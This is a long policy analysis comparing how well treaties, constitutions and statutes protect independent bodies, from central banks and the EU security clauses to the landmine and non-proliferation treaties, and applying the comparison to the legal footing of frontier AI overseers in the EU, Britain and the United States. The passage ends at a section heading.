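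Thomas Drechsel used archives to count some of those private contacts, covering personal interactions between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had about 160, and Bill Clinton had six. Most of these interactions were not attempts at pressure, so Drechsel used Nixon's well-documented campaign for easy money before the 1972 election to separate pressure from ordinary business. He estimated that such pressure raised prices lastingly without increasing output. The governors had the same removal protection under Nixon and Clinton, but the two presidents behaved differently, and the Federal Reserve's chairmen responded differently.

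### Does harder-to-amend law do better?

Most of this research can't show how well an ordinary statute protects an independent agency, because Cukierman's index scores a law's content but not how hard the law is to change. A clause gets the same score in a constitution as in a statute that parliament could repeal next week. An exception is a 2003 International Monetary Fund study by Eva Gutiérrez, which found that countries in Latin America and the Caribbean that protected their central bank in the constitution had lower inflation than those that did not. That is encouraging for entrenchment, but it doesn't prove that the constitutions caused the difference. A country that amends its constitution to protect its central bank may simply have more voters who are tired of inflation, which is Adam Posen's objection again.

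The evidence from individual countries is mixed. In Turkey, a decree in 2018 abolished the central bank governor's fixed five-year term, and President Erdoğan then dismissed three governors in less than two years. He dismissed the last of them, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised interest rates, and inflation passed 80% the following year. A term fixed in the constitution would at least have forced Erdoğan to amend the constitution or violate it openly. But Venezuela's 1999 constitution bars the central bank from taking directions from the government or financing its deficits, much as Articles 123 and 130 do. The bank financed the deficits anyway, and by 2018 Venezuela had one of the worst hyperinflations on record.

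Work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in 2008 helps explain the pattern. They found that central bank independence reforms reduced inflation most in countries where the rest of the political system moderately restrained the government. Where nothing restrained it, the government ignored the reform, and where restraints were already strong, the reform had little left to improve. They studied independence laws in general, but the same reasoning should apply to legal rank, which would then matter most under a government willing to repeal a statute but hesitant to defy its courts. Erdoğan's government might have fit that description in 2018, though his treatment of Turkey's judges makes that doubtful.

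## What happens to treaties and constitutions when states invoke security?

A government that would obey its courts over interest rates may not obey them when it believes the country is in danger, and judges may be less willing to stop it. Security concerns have tested several treaties and constitutional rules outside central banking, some in the past two years.

### The security clauses in the EU treaties

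Under Article 4(2) TEU, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments have often argued that this puts anything they do for national security outside EU law. Some EU laws, including the AI Act, also contain their own national security exclusions.

Articles 346 and 347 of the TFEU are more specific. Article 346 lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, and take the measures "it considers necessary" to protect those interests in connection with making or trading arms. The arms clause covers only products on a list that the Council drew up in 1958, and a state may not use it to distort competition in goods that have no specifically military purpose. Article 347 is written on the assumption that governments will take emergency measures during war, a serious threat of war or grave internal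 disorder. It requires them to consult each other so that these measures disturb the single market as little as possible.

The Court of Justice has not accepted that each government is its own judge under the arms clause, although the phrase "it considers necessary" could be read that way. In December 2009 it ruled against six member states that had relied on the clause to import military equipment without paying EU customs duties. It held that a state must prove that it needs such an exemption to protect its essential security interests, and that wanting cheaper equipment is not enough.

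Article 347 is less settled. In 1994 Greece imposed a trade embargo on the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia, claiming a threat of war, and the Commission sued. Advocate General Francis Jacobs thought judges could do little more than check that the claim was not wholly unreasonable, but Greece lifted the embargo and the Commission dropped the case before the Court could rule. A government at war might cite Article 347 to justify making its central bank lend to it, and the Court has never had to decide whether that would work.

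### Phone records and national security

The Court answered the argument from Article 4(2) most fully on 6 October 2020, in two judgments about records of people's calls and internet use. Such records show whom people contacted, when and from where, but not what they said. In *Privacy International*, British law let a minister order telecom companies to give the intelligence agencies these records in bulk. In *La Quadrature du Net*, French and Belgian law made companies store everyone's records in case the authorities needed them later.

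The Court held that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is national security. EU privacy law applies when a state makes private companies store or hand over data, because the state is then regulating those companies. It does not apply when the state's own agencies intercept communications without involving the companies.

Governments did better on the substance. Since 2014 the Court had refused to allow mass retention of such records to fight crime. It now accepted that a state may order companies to keep everyone's records if it faces a genuine and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, though the state can renew it. A court or an independent body must be able to check that the threat exists, and its decision must be binding. The Court rejected Britain's bulk transfers because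 they covered everyone without distinction.

The French case went back to the country's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, which in April 2021 declined to reject the ruling as ultra vires. But it said it would not apply EU law if doing so left a requirement of the French constitution, such as protecting the nation against terrorism, without an effective guarantee. It then avoided a conflict by reading the Court of Justice's judgment generously. It ruled that France faced a serious threat, so companies could go on storing everyone's records as long as the government reassessed the threat at least once a year. The police could also obtain some of these records when investigating serious crimes. A year later the Court of Justice held, in an Irish case, that the police may not use records kept for national security in this way.

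So the government formally lost the argument about jurisdiction but kept most of what it wanted. Berthélémy and Lund, who campaign for digital rights, report in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention* (2026) that data retention for national security has become permanent in practice in both France and Denmark. They think the Court began to "cave in" in 2020. The Court may soon relax its limits further, because in September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar suggested that it should no longer rule out mass retention merely because the purpose is to fight crime.

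Secrecy can weaken review even where a court has jurisdiction. *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes how Hungary's security agencies can declare a foreigner a threat in an opinion that binds the immigration authority, without telling either the authority or the foreigner the reasons. Judges can read the file, but the person affected can't answer it, and the authority can't weigh whether expulsion is proportionate. The Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that states may restrict the right to an effective remedy only as far as strictly necessary. In 2026 it was still defending the right to know against Hungary's practice.

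### How the Russian assets stayed frozen

As long as the freeze on the Russian central bank's assets was an ordinary EU sanction, any one government could end it by refusing to renew it, as Hungary had threatened to do. On 12 December 2025, most of the other governments bypassed that veto without amending the treaties.

They used Article 122 TFEU, which lets the Council adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation" on a Commission proposal, by qualified majority and without a vote in the European Parliament. The resulting law, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600*, prohibits any transfer of the assets to the Russian central bank. It also stops Russia from enforcing in the EU any judgment or arbitration award it wins over the freeze. The Commission must review the regulation every year, but the freeze has no expiry date. It is supposed to end once Russia has stopped the war, has paid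 Ukraine enough for reconstruction, and no longer seriously threatens the EU's economy.

*Article 122 TFEU*, an analysis by the Swedish research institute SIEPS, notes that the Council adopted the regulation only nine days after the Commission proposed it. The Council adopted five regulations under Article 122 in the twelve years before 2022, six more in 2022 and 2023, and two in 2025.

The Council had to explain why freezing a foreign state's money, which looks like foreign policy, was an economic measure. It argued that Russia's budget was under strain and that Russia would spend any returned money on the war and on sabotage and other covert attacks inside the EU. The war and the attacks would further hurt European economies. Average growth in the median member state in 2022 and 2023 was 1.9 percentage points below the Commission's pre-invasion forecast.

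Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp reject this reasoning in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025). Article 40 TEU forbids the EU to use its other powers to bypass foreign policy procedures, and the Court of Justice decides which power applies by a measure's main purpose. The new freeze is worded almost exactly like the old one, which the Council had adopted as a sanction. They see no reason why the same act should punish Russia in one text and protect the economy in another. A reader, Bruno Immanuel Striebel, objected that the Court has not yet interpreted Article 40 in its current form and has sometimes let the EU pursue foreign policy aims through other powers. Leichsenring and Popp agreed that the point is open but thought the main purpose here was obvious.

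They are probably right about the purpose. Nearly every security threat eventually damages the economy, so the Council's argument could turn Article 122 into a general way round national vetoes. Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the decision should not become a precedent. But the Court may be more lenient, since in *Gauweiler* it accepted the ECB's stated objective for a plan that looked a lot like economic policy.

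The switch to Article 122 exposed the freeze to the EU courts, which have little jurisdiction over foreign policy but can review a regulation made under that article. In September 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed a Hungarian challenge to aid for Ukraine drawn from the frozen assets for lack of jurisdiction over foreign policy, according to Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026). On 27 February 2026 the Russian central bank asked the same court to annul the freeze regulation, according to Kyiv Post's *Bank of Russia Challenges EU Sovereign Asset Freeze in EU Court*. In October the court let twelve member states join the bank's case, the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reported in *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026).

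Even a defeat for the Council might not release the money, because SIEPS expects the judges to keep the regulation's effects in place. The Parliament was similarly reluctant to undo a security measure when it sued in August 2025 over a different use of Article 122, a scheme of loans for defence purchases. It contested the legal basis but asked for the scheme to keep running until the Court ruled, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*.

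News of the ECB's refusal to backstop the Ukraine loan came ten days before the Council froze the assets under Article 122. The ban on monetary financing and the veto on sanctions are both set out in the treaties, but governments could not get around the ban without help from an independent body. The veto depended on a vague boundary between economic and foreign policy, and the governments that wanted to cross that boundary could decide for themselves, at least at first, where it lay.

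### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, had 166 parties in 2025. A state can withdraw without the consent of the others, but Article 20 requires it to give six months' notice and fully explain its reasons. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025) quotes their statement that threats to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased". Finland's prime minister announced a similar plan in April. Russia never joined the convention and has used mines in Ukraine, so the five countries would have faced an invader armed with a weapon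 they had given up. The chair of the Latvian parliament's foreign affairs committee said that leaving would give the armed forces "room for manoeuvre" (Saeima, *Latvia to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*, 2025).

Few legislators in any of the five parliaments opposed leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Latvia's parliament voted 66 to 14 to withdraw (The Baltic Times, *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*, 2025). Lithuania's needed 85 votes, three-fifths of all its members, and got 107 with none against (Kyiv Independent, *Lithuanian parliament backs denunciation of anti-personnel mine ban convention*). In Estonia, 81 of 101 members voted to leave (Sytas, *Estonian parliament votes to withdraw from landmines treaty*, 2025). Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 (Opanasenko, *Finland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*),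 and Poland's lower house voted 413 to 15 (Meduza, *Polish lawmakers vote to withdraw from landmine ban treaty*, 2025).

The Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The remaining parties could do little about it. At their annual meeting in December they expressed "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for four other countries, criticised as too weak. Human Rights Watch argued in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) that the five states were putting civilians at risk unnecessarily.

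The Ottawa Convention bars states from leaving during a war, when they are most likely to want to, and so gives a worried state a reason to leave early. Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, think this helps explain why Ukraine's neighbours left while they lawfully could. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, arguing that nobody could have foreseen such a war when it joined. The other parties replied that the convention does not allow suspension. Delval and Rogers also find Ukraine's argument hard to sustain, since the convention exists to restrain the use of mines in war. Ukraine therefore remains legally bound, but it has used anti-personnel mines intensively since the invasion.

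National law added hardly any protection. An ordinary Estonian statute also banned the transfer of these mines, and it was still in force after Estonia left the convention. A parliamentary committee then introduced a bill to repeal the ban, according to the Riigikogu's *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines*.

The convention did have lasting effects. Poland had dismantled its entire stockpile by 2016, according to Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression*, so it did not have mines immediately after leaving. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose in 2025 to stay in the convention.

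### Seventeen days to amend a constitution

Germany changed its constitution in less time than its neighbours needed to leave a treaty. Since 2009 the constitution, called the Basic Law, has limited the federal government's structural deficit (the deficit adjusted for booms and recessions) to 0.35% of annual output. Amending it takes two-thirds of both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states.

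At first, a court enforced the limit. The rule allows extra borrowing in an emergency beyond the government's control, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz's coalition tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The Christian Democrats in the Bundestag sued, and in November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the transfer because it required a clear link between the emergency and the spending. The ruling left a gap in the budget, and a year later the coalition collapsed in a dispute over how to pay for its plans.

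Germany's Christian Democrats, led by Friedrich Merz, had campaigned on keeping the constitutional debt limit and won the election of 23 February 2025. Five days later President Trump quarrelled publicly with President Zelensky of Ukraine in the White House, which deepened European fears that the United States would stop defending its allies. On 4 March Merz and the Social Democrats announced that they would exempt defence spending above 1% of annual output from the limit. The final amendment also covered civil protection, the intelligence services and aid to countries under unlawful attack. It also allowed a €500 billion infrastructure fund, which had much less to do with security.

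The parties also had a tactical reason to hurry. The far-right AfD and the Left Party would together hold more than a third of the seats in the newly elected Bundestag, enough to block an amendment, so the outgoing Bundestag met again to vote on it. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected urgent applications to stop the sessions because the old parliament keeps its powers until the new one convenes. The Greens, whose votes Merz needed, agreed after he promised €100 billion for climate measures. On 18 March the Bundestag approved the amendment by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed. The Bundesrat approved it on 21 March with 53 of its 69 votes, with 46 needed.

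The two-thirds rule gave the Greens bargaining power and changed the amendment's content, but it did not slow its passage. Such a rule protects the constitution by letting a large minority block amendments. In March 2025, voters had already elected a minority large enough to do so, but it had not yet taken its seats.

### North Korea's last day of notice

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, has an exit clause for security emergencies. Under Article X, a state may leave if "it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council and state what those events are, but nobody has the power to reject its reasons.

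North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance, demanded access to two sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. On 12 March North Korea announced it would withdraw, citing American and South Korean military exercises and accusing the agency of bias. The United States negotiated during the treaty's three-month notice period, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

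That agreement broke down in late 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier. This argument was dubious, since the notice period is meant to give other states time to respond to the reasons for withdrawal. But the other parties never formally settled whether or when North Korea had left. The Security Council discussed the matter that April but took no action, and it imposed broad sanctions only after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006.

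### When a tribunal examines the claim

World trade law has a security clause about as permissive as Article X, but a tribunal can examine how states use it. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2016 Russia restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods across its territory to Central Asia. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Russia replied that no panel could review its security claim. The United States agreed with Russia on that point.

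The panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* disagreed with both in its April 2019 report. It decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and found one in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine since 2014. It let Russia define its own essential interests, provided Russia did so in good faith and its measures had some plausible connection with those interests. Russia met this low standard and won the case.

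Other governments have failed the same test. In 2020 a WTO panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no connection between that emergency and the Saudi refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022 panels found that American tariffs on steel and aluminium did not respond to an emergency in international relations. The United States said it would keep the tariffs and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had lacked the judges to hear any case since 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The findings on the tariffs therefore never became binding.

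National courts have more influence over governments that are used to obeying them. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike, saying that the troops needed the steel. In June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. He returned the mills at once, and the strike went ahead and lasted more than seven weeks. Yet in 1944 the same court had upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The judges were more willing to resist a president who was acting without Congress. Congress had backed the removal policy with criminal penalties, but in 1947 it had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and decided against it.

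### What made an override harder

All the rules in this table had treaty or constitutional rank. The last row shows, for comparison, the amendment the EU made for its rescue fund during the euro crisis.

| Rule | Whose agreement was enough | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine treaty (exit) | The departing state's alone | Six months from notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (exit) | The departing state's alone | Three months from notice, though North Korea gave one day in 2003 |
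| German debt limit (amendment) | Two-thirds of both chambers | 17 days from announcement to final vote |
| National veto over the Russian asset freeze (bypassed) | A qualified majority of EU governments | Nine days from proposal to adoption |
| Article 136 TFEU (amendment) | All EU member states | Thirty months |

The number of parties to a treaty matters only if they have to consent. The landmine convention's 166 members protected it no better than six would have, because each could leave without the others' agreement. A state can also leave the EU on its own, but it would lose far more than the five countries that left the landmine treaty, which gave up little that they still wanted. A notice period helps if the other parties can use it to offer the departing state something. The United States could do that for North Korea in 1993, but the other parties to the landmine treaty had no way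 to make Russia less threatening.

Agreement among politicians mattered more than legal form. Lithuania's three-fifths and Germany's two-thirds requirements would have stopped a divided parliament, but the main parties in both countries wanted the changes. Courts were most successful when politicians disagreed. The Christian Democrats brought the case against Scholz's budget, and Truman had acted without Congress. No court in these cases permanently stopped a security measure that nearly all the leading parties supported.

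Courts still affected what governments had to do. After the German ruling of 2023, Merz could no longer expect to get round the debt limit with an accounting device, so he had to amend it openly and bargain for the votes. The data-retention rulings obliged France to restate its reasons each year, though the storage continued. These gains are modest, but they give opponents a regular chance to challenge the security claim once the danger has passed.

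The cases may also make entrenched rules look weaker than they are. When a government considers breaking a treaty but quietly decides that the consequences would be too serious, there is no lawsuit or vote to count.

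## Who oversees frontier AI now, and on what legal footing?

No treaty or constitution protects the independence of the main public bodies that examine frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The EU, Britain and the United States each run theirs as an office inside a larger executive body, and only the EU's can give companies binding orders. When the US government blocked two models in June 2026, it used a security power that its evaluation office does not have.

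### Three offices and their masters

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | No statute | No statute of its own |
| Who can instruct it | The Commission | The technology secretary | The commerce secretary |
| Who can remove its head | The Commission | The technology department | The commerce secretary |
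| Who controls its money | The Commission, within the EU budget | The technology department, within its budget from Parliament | The Commerce Department, within its budget from Congress |
| Who can end its powers | The European Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Ministers | The commerce secretary |

The EU AI Office has the firmest legal footing of the three. The Commission set it up in January 2024, and the AI Act, an EU regulation, came into force that August. The Office can demand documents about general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can also test a model and require the company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies don't need the Office's permission to release a model,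 so the Office will usually be dealing with one already in use.

Legally, all these powers belong to the Commission, and the Office exercises them on its behalf. The treaties forbid national governments from instructing the commissioners, which gives the Office some indirect protection, but nothing comparable protects it from the commissioners. OLAF, the anti-fraud office in the ECB's 2003 court case, is also a Commission department, but its director may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Act has no such rule for the AI Office. If the Commission wanted to avoid a trade dispute with Washington, it could tell the Office to enforce the rules less strictly against an American company, and the officials would have little legal ground to refuse.

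Britain's institute and CAISI are even easier to control, because their governments could create and change them without asking the legislature. British ministers founded theirs as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, then renamed it and turned its work towards security threats in February 2025. The Biden administration also set up an American AI Safety Institute in 2023. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, replaced it with CAISI in June 2025, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* notes that the centre still exists only because he created it.

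Both offices test models with the companies' consent. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that each company in the United States decides whether to grant access, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. An evaluator can therefore lose its information without any government interfering. It can also fall behind for lack of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a duty to submit models for testing before release would be effective only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up. A government that disliked such a duty could weaken it by cutting CAISI's funding, without changing the law.

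### A law revised before it fully applied

The AI Act took more than three years to negotiate, and the Commission proposed changing it less than sixteen months after it came into force. Many of its rules cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assessing loan applicants, and were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, and argued that companies could not comply on time because the technical standards they needed were late. Industry had also lobbied hard for a delay.

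The European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules for these uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. They postponed the rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, by a year, to 2 August 2028. This change did not need every government's consent, unlike the treaty amendment of the euro crisis, which took thirty months.

The omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, and the Commission also used it to seek a larger role for the AI Office in supervising products built on such models. Amending ordinary legislation can therefore also strengthen an overseer. Rules written in 2024 may already suit the technology badly, which is an argument against fixing the details of AI law in a treaty. But this flexibility also means that the next Parliament and Council can change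 the Office's powers.

### Where the AI laws stop

Article 2(3) of the AI Act preserves the member states' powers over national security. It also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity". The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor that builds a targeting system for an army, as well as the army itself. By contrast, the Court of Justice's 2020 rulings on phone records kept national security measures within EU law when private companies had to carry them out.

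The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the Act still covers the civilian sales. A frontier model on general sale therefore stays under the AI Office's supervision even if intelligence agencies also use it. A version built only for those agencies would be excluded, and the company and its government customer would be the first to decide whether a version qualified.

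In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it that day. Article 3(2) lets a state exclude activities that protect its national security interests, provided it still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention without conditions.

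Article 26 of the convention is the closest thing in current AI law to Article 130 TFEU. It requires each party to have a body that oversees compliance, and to ensure that this body works "independently and impartially" with enough powers, expertise and resources. But the body's task is to check that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the convention gives it no specific power to stop a dangerous model. The convention also has no court of its own to enforce Article 26. A state can leave by giving about three months' notice, half of what the landmine treaty requires.

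### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless imposed export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the two most advanced models from the American company Anthropic. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology away from foreign users, but these forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July. Six days after the decision, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what legal authority the department had relied on, what technical evaluations it had made and what criteria it was applying (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members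 of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, then held back its own new model, GPT-5.6. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the company said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared it for a general launch. The think tank regards this as effectively government approval, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. That seems right, since a request is hard to refuse when the government has just compelled a competitor.

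By late July officials were reportedly close to a final version of the review framework, but it was still unclear which models it would cover, how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). In August five Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

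In June 2026 the government used its security power to restrict models. The more common worry is that fear of a rival will lead a government to release a system the overseer wants to stop. The episode is evidence that security officials can also be the more cautious side, at least for a few weeks. It doesn't show that an overseer could resist them, because no independent body had made a decision for the government to overrule.

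The episode also shows how little a government with this power has to explain. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended the restrictions on both companies. Outsiders could not tell whether the models had become safer or the companies had offered something else. Courts might not have found out either, since the main export control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agency action. Lutnick's department imposed the controls and also houses CAISI, so he could have replaced an evaluator who disagreed with him.

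### Auditors whom the companies hire

The administration has since preferred agreements to orders. On 29 September it issued another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an accord with AI companies. The vice president presented the accord as a way of working with the industry instead of regulating it (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump then announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*), which adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

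The accord is nonbinding, and on 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that they also set January dates for control standards and for reviews by their boards, and lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

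This arrangement can start within weeks, which no statute could, but it has almost no protection. The president can revoke an executive order at any time, a company can drop a nonbinding promise, and an auditor who finds too much may lose the client. Nguyen and colleagues see a similar danger in any evaluator the industry pays, and compare it to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms whose bonds they rated.

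### A private regulator with public powers

A more durable idea is to model an AI overseer on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for frontier AI. Days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan along these lines, which treasury secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under Google's version, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States.

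Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, thinks it could write rules more quickly and with more expertise than a government agency. It could also recover some of the independence that agencies have lost. After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of almost any federal agency, so the choice of agency hardly affects how independent AI supervision would be. The president could not dismiss the directors of a private non-profit. In Thomas's design, only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. A charge on companies that supply computing power, within limits set by statute, would fund the body, so Congress could not use the annual budget to put pressure on it.

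This would obstruct the removal and funding routes quite well, but it would do much less to prevent instructions. American courts do not let private bodies make binding law on their own, so the government supervisor would have to approve every rule, could write its own rules if the body failed to respond adequately to a request, and would hear appeals. The supervisor could also veto new board members. A president who wanted a model released could tell the supervisor to overturn the decision that blocked it. Thomas would make the supervisor give reasons when it writes rules, but his only safeguard against such a reversal is a further appeal to a federal court, where judges might defer to a president who cited national security.

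Courts may narrow the body's independence further. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. By the same logic, a private AI regulator might need a government official's agreement before it could keep a company out of the market. The accounting board that Congress created in 2002 was also legally a private non-profit, but the SEC appointed its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated them as government officers and struck down part of their removal protection. A board that chose its own members would be in a stronger position. Someone would still have to choose the first members, and Thomas suggests that Congress either name them in the statute or set up a selection committee.

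National security raises a problem that FINRA never had. Nguyen and colleagues note that tests of frontier models will produce secrets, such as new ways to break into computer networks, and that a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies. They want classification rules set before the first such finding, because security designations tend to expand when nobody has defined them. Without such rules, the intelligence agencies could end up controlling the regulator's information and much of what it could say in public.

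### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would give a legal basis to something close to the administration's informal practice. Independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check the companies' work, would carry out the evaluations. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

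The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This would largely solve the access problem, since a company could no longer decide what the evaluators saw. CAISI could limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities and require human oversight of its research. The commerce secretary would decide whether to block a release.

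None of the bills creates an overseer that could hold out against the president. Any regulator inside the Commerce Department would answer to the commerce secretary, who is a member of the cabinet. Congress could add removal protection, but under *Slaughter* it would probably be void for a body that enforces the law against companies. The drafts do little to make the overseer independent. A June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have established CAISI by statute under a director appointed by the secretary, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The July version gave the rule-making power to a new under secretary instead. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the secretary would appoint this officer without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms all the department's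 other under secretaries. A confirmation hearing doesn't protect anyone from dismissal, but it makes it harder for a president to install a loyalist quietly.

The SAFE draft would depend more on the secretary at first, because the power to issue emergency orders would start almost at once, while most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then the secretary could halt a model, much as in June, without most of the standards and testing that are supposed to inform such decisions. A statute would at least establish the legal source of that power, which the four members of Congress had to ask about.

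The bills would all leave stronger state laws in place, which is one obstacle to a federal override. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". If a president told the federal regulator not to act, California could still enforce its own AI safety law, and the president can't dismiss the state's attorney general. But this protection is also only statutory, because a later Congress could override the state laws. States also have no access to the classified information behind a security claim.

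### Britain's compact and the missing treaty

Britain has made the most ambitious international proposal. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Because the G20 includes the United States and China, the compact could include both main rivals. But Burnham has outlined principles, not a treaty or an international body with power to block a model. He has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, so the UK AI Security Institute has no statutory basis for now.

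None of these proposals would entrench an AI overseer in a treaty or constitution. The three American bills would become ordinary statutes, as would the legislation that a FINRA-style body needs to make its rules binding.

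## Would a treaty or constitution shield an AI overseer better than a statute?

A treaty or constitution would probably shield an AI overseer better than a statute, but by less than the ECB's record suggests. It can turn an override that would take parliament a day into an open breach of the law, which many governments would hesitate to commit. It offers little protection against a government willing to break the law, and it does little about military uses of AI, which the states drafting such a rule would probably exclude.

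### A blocked model and three weeks to deploy it

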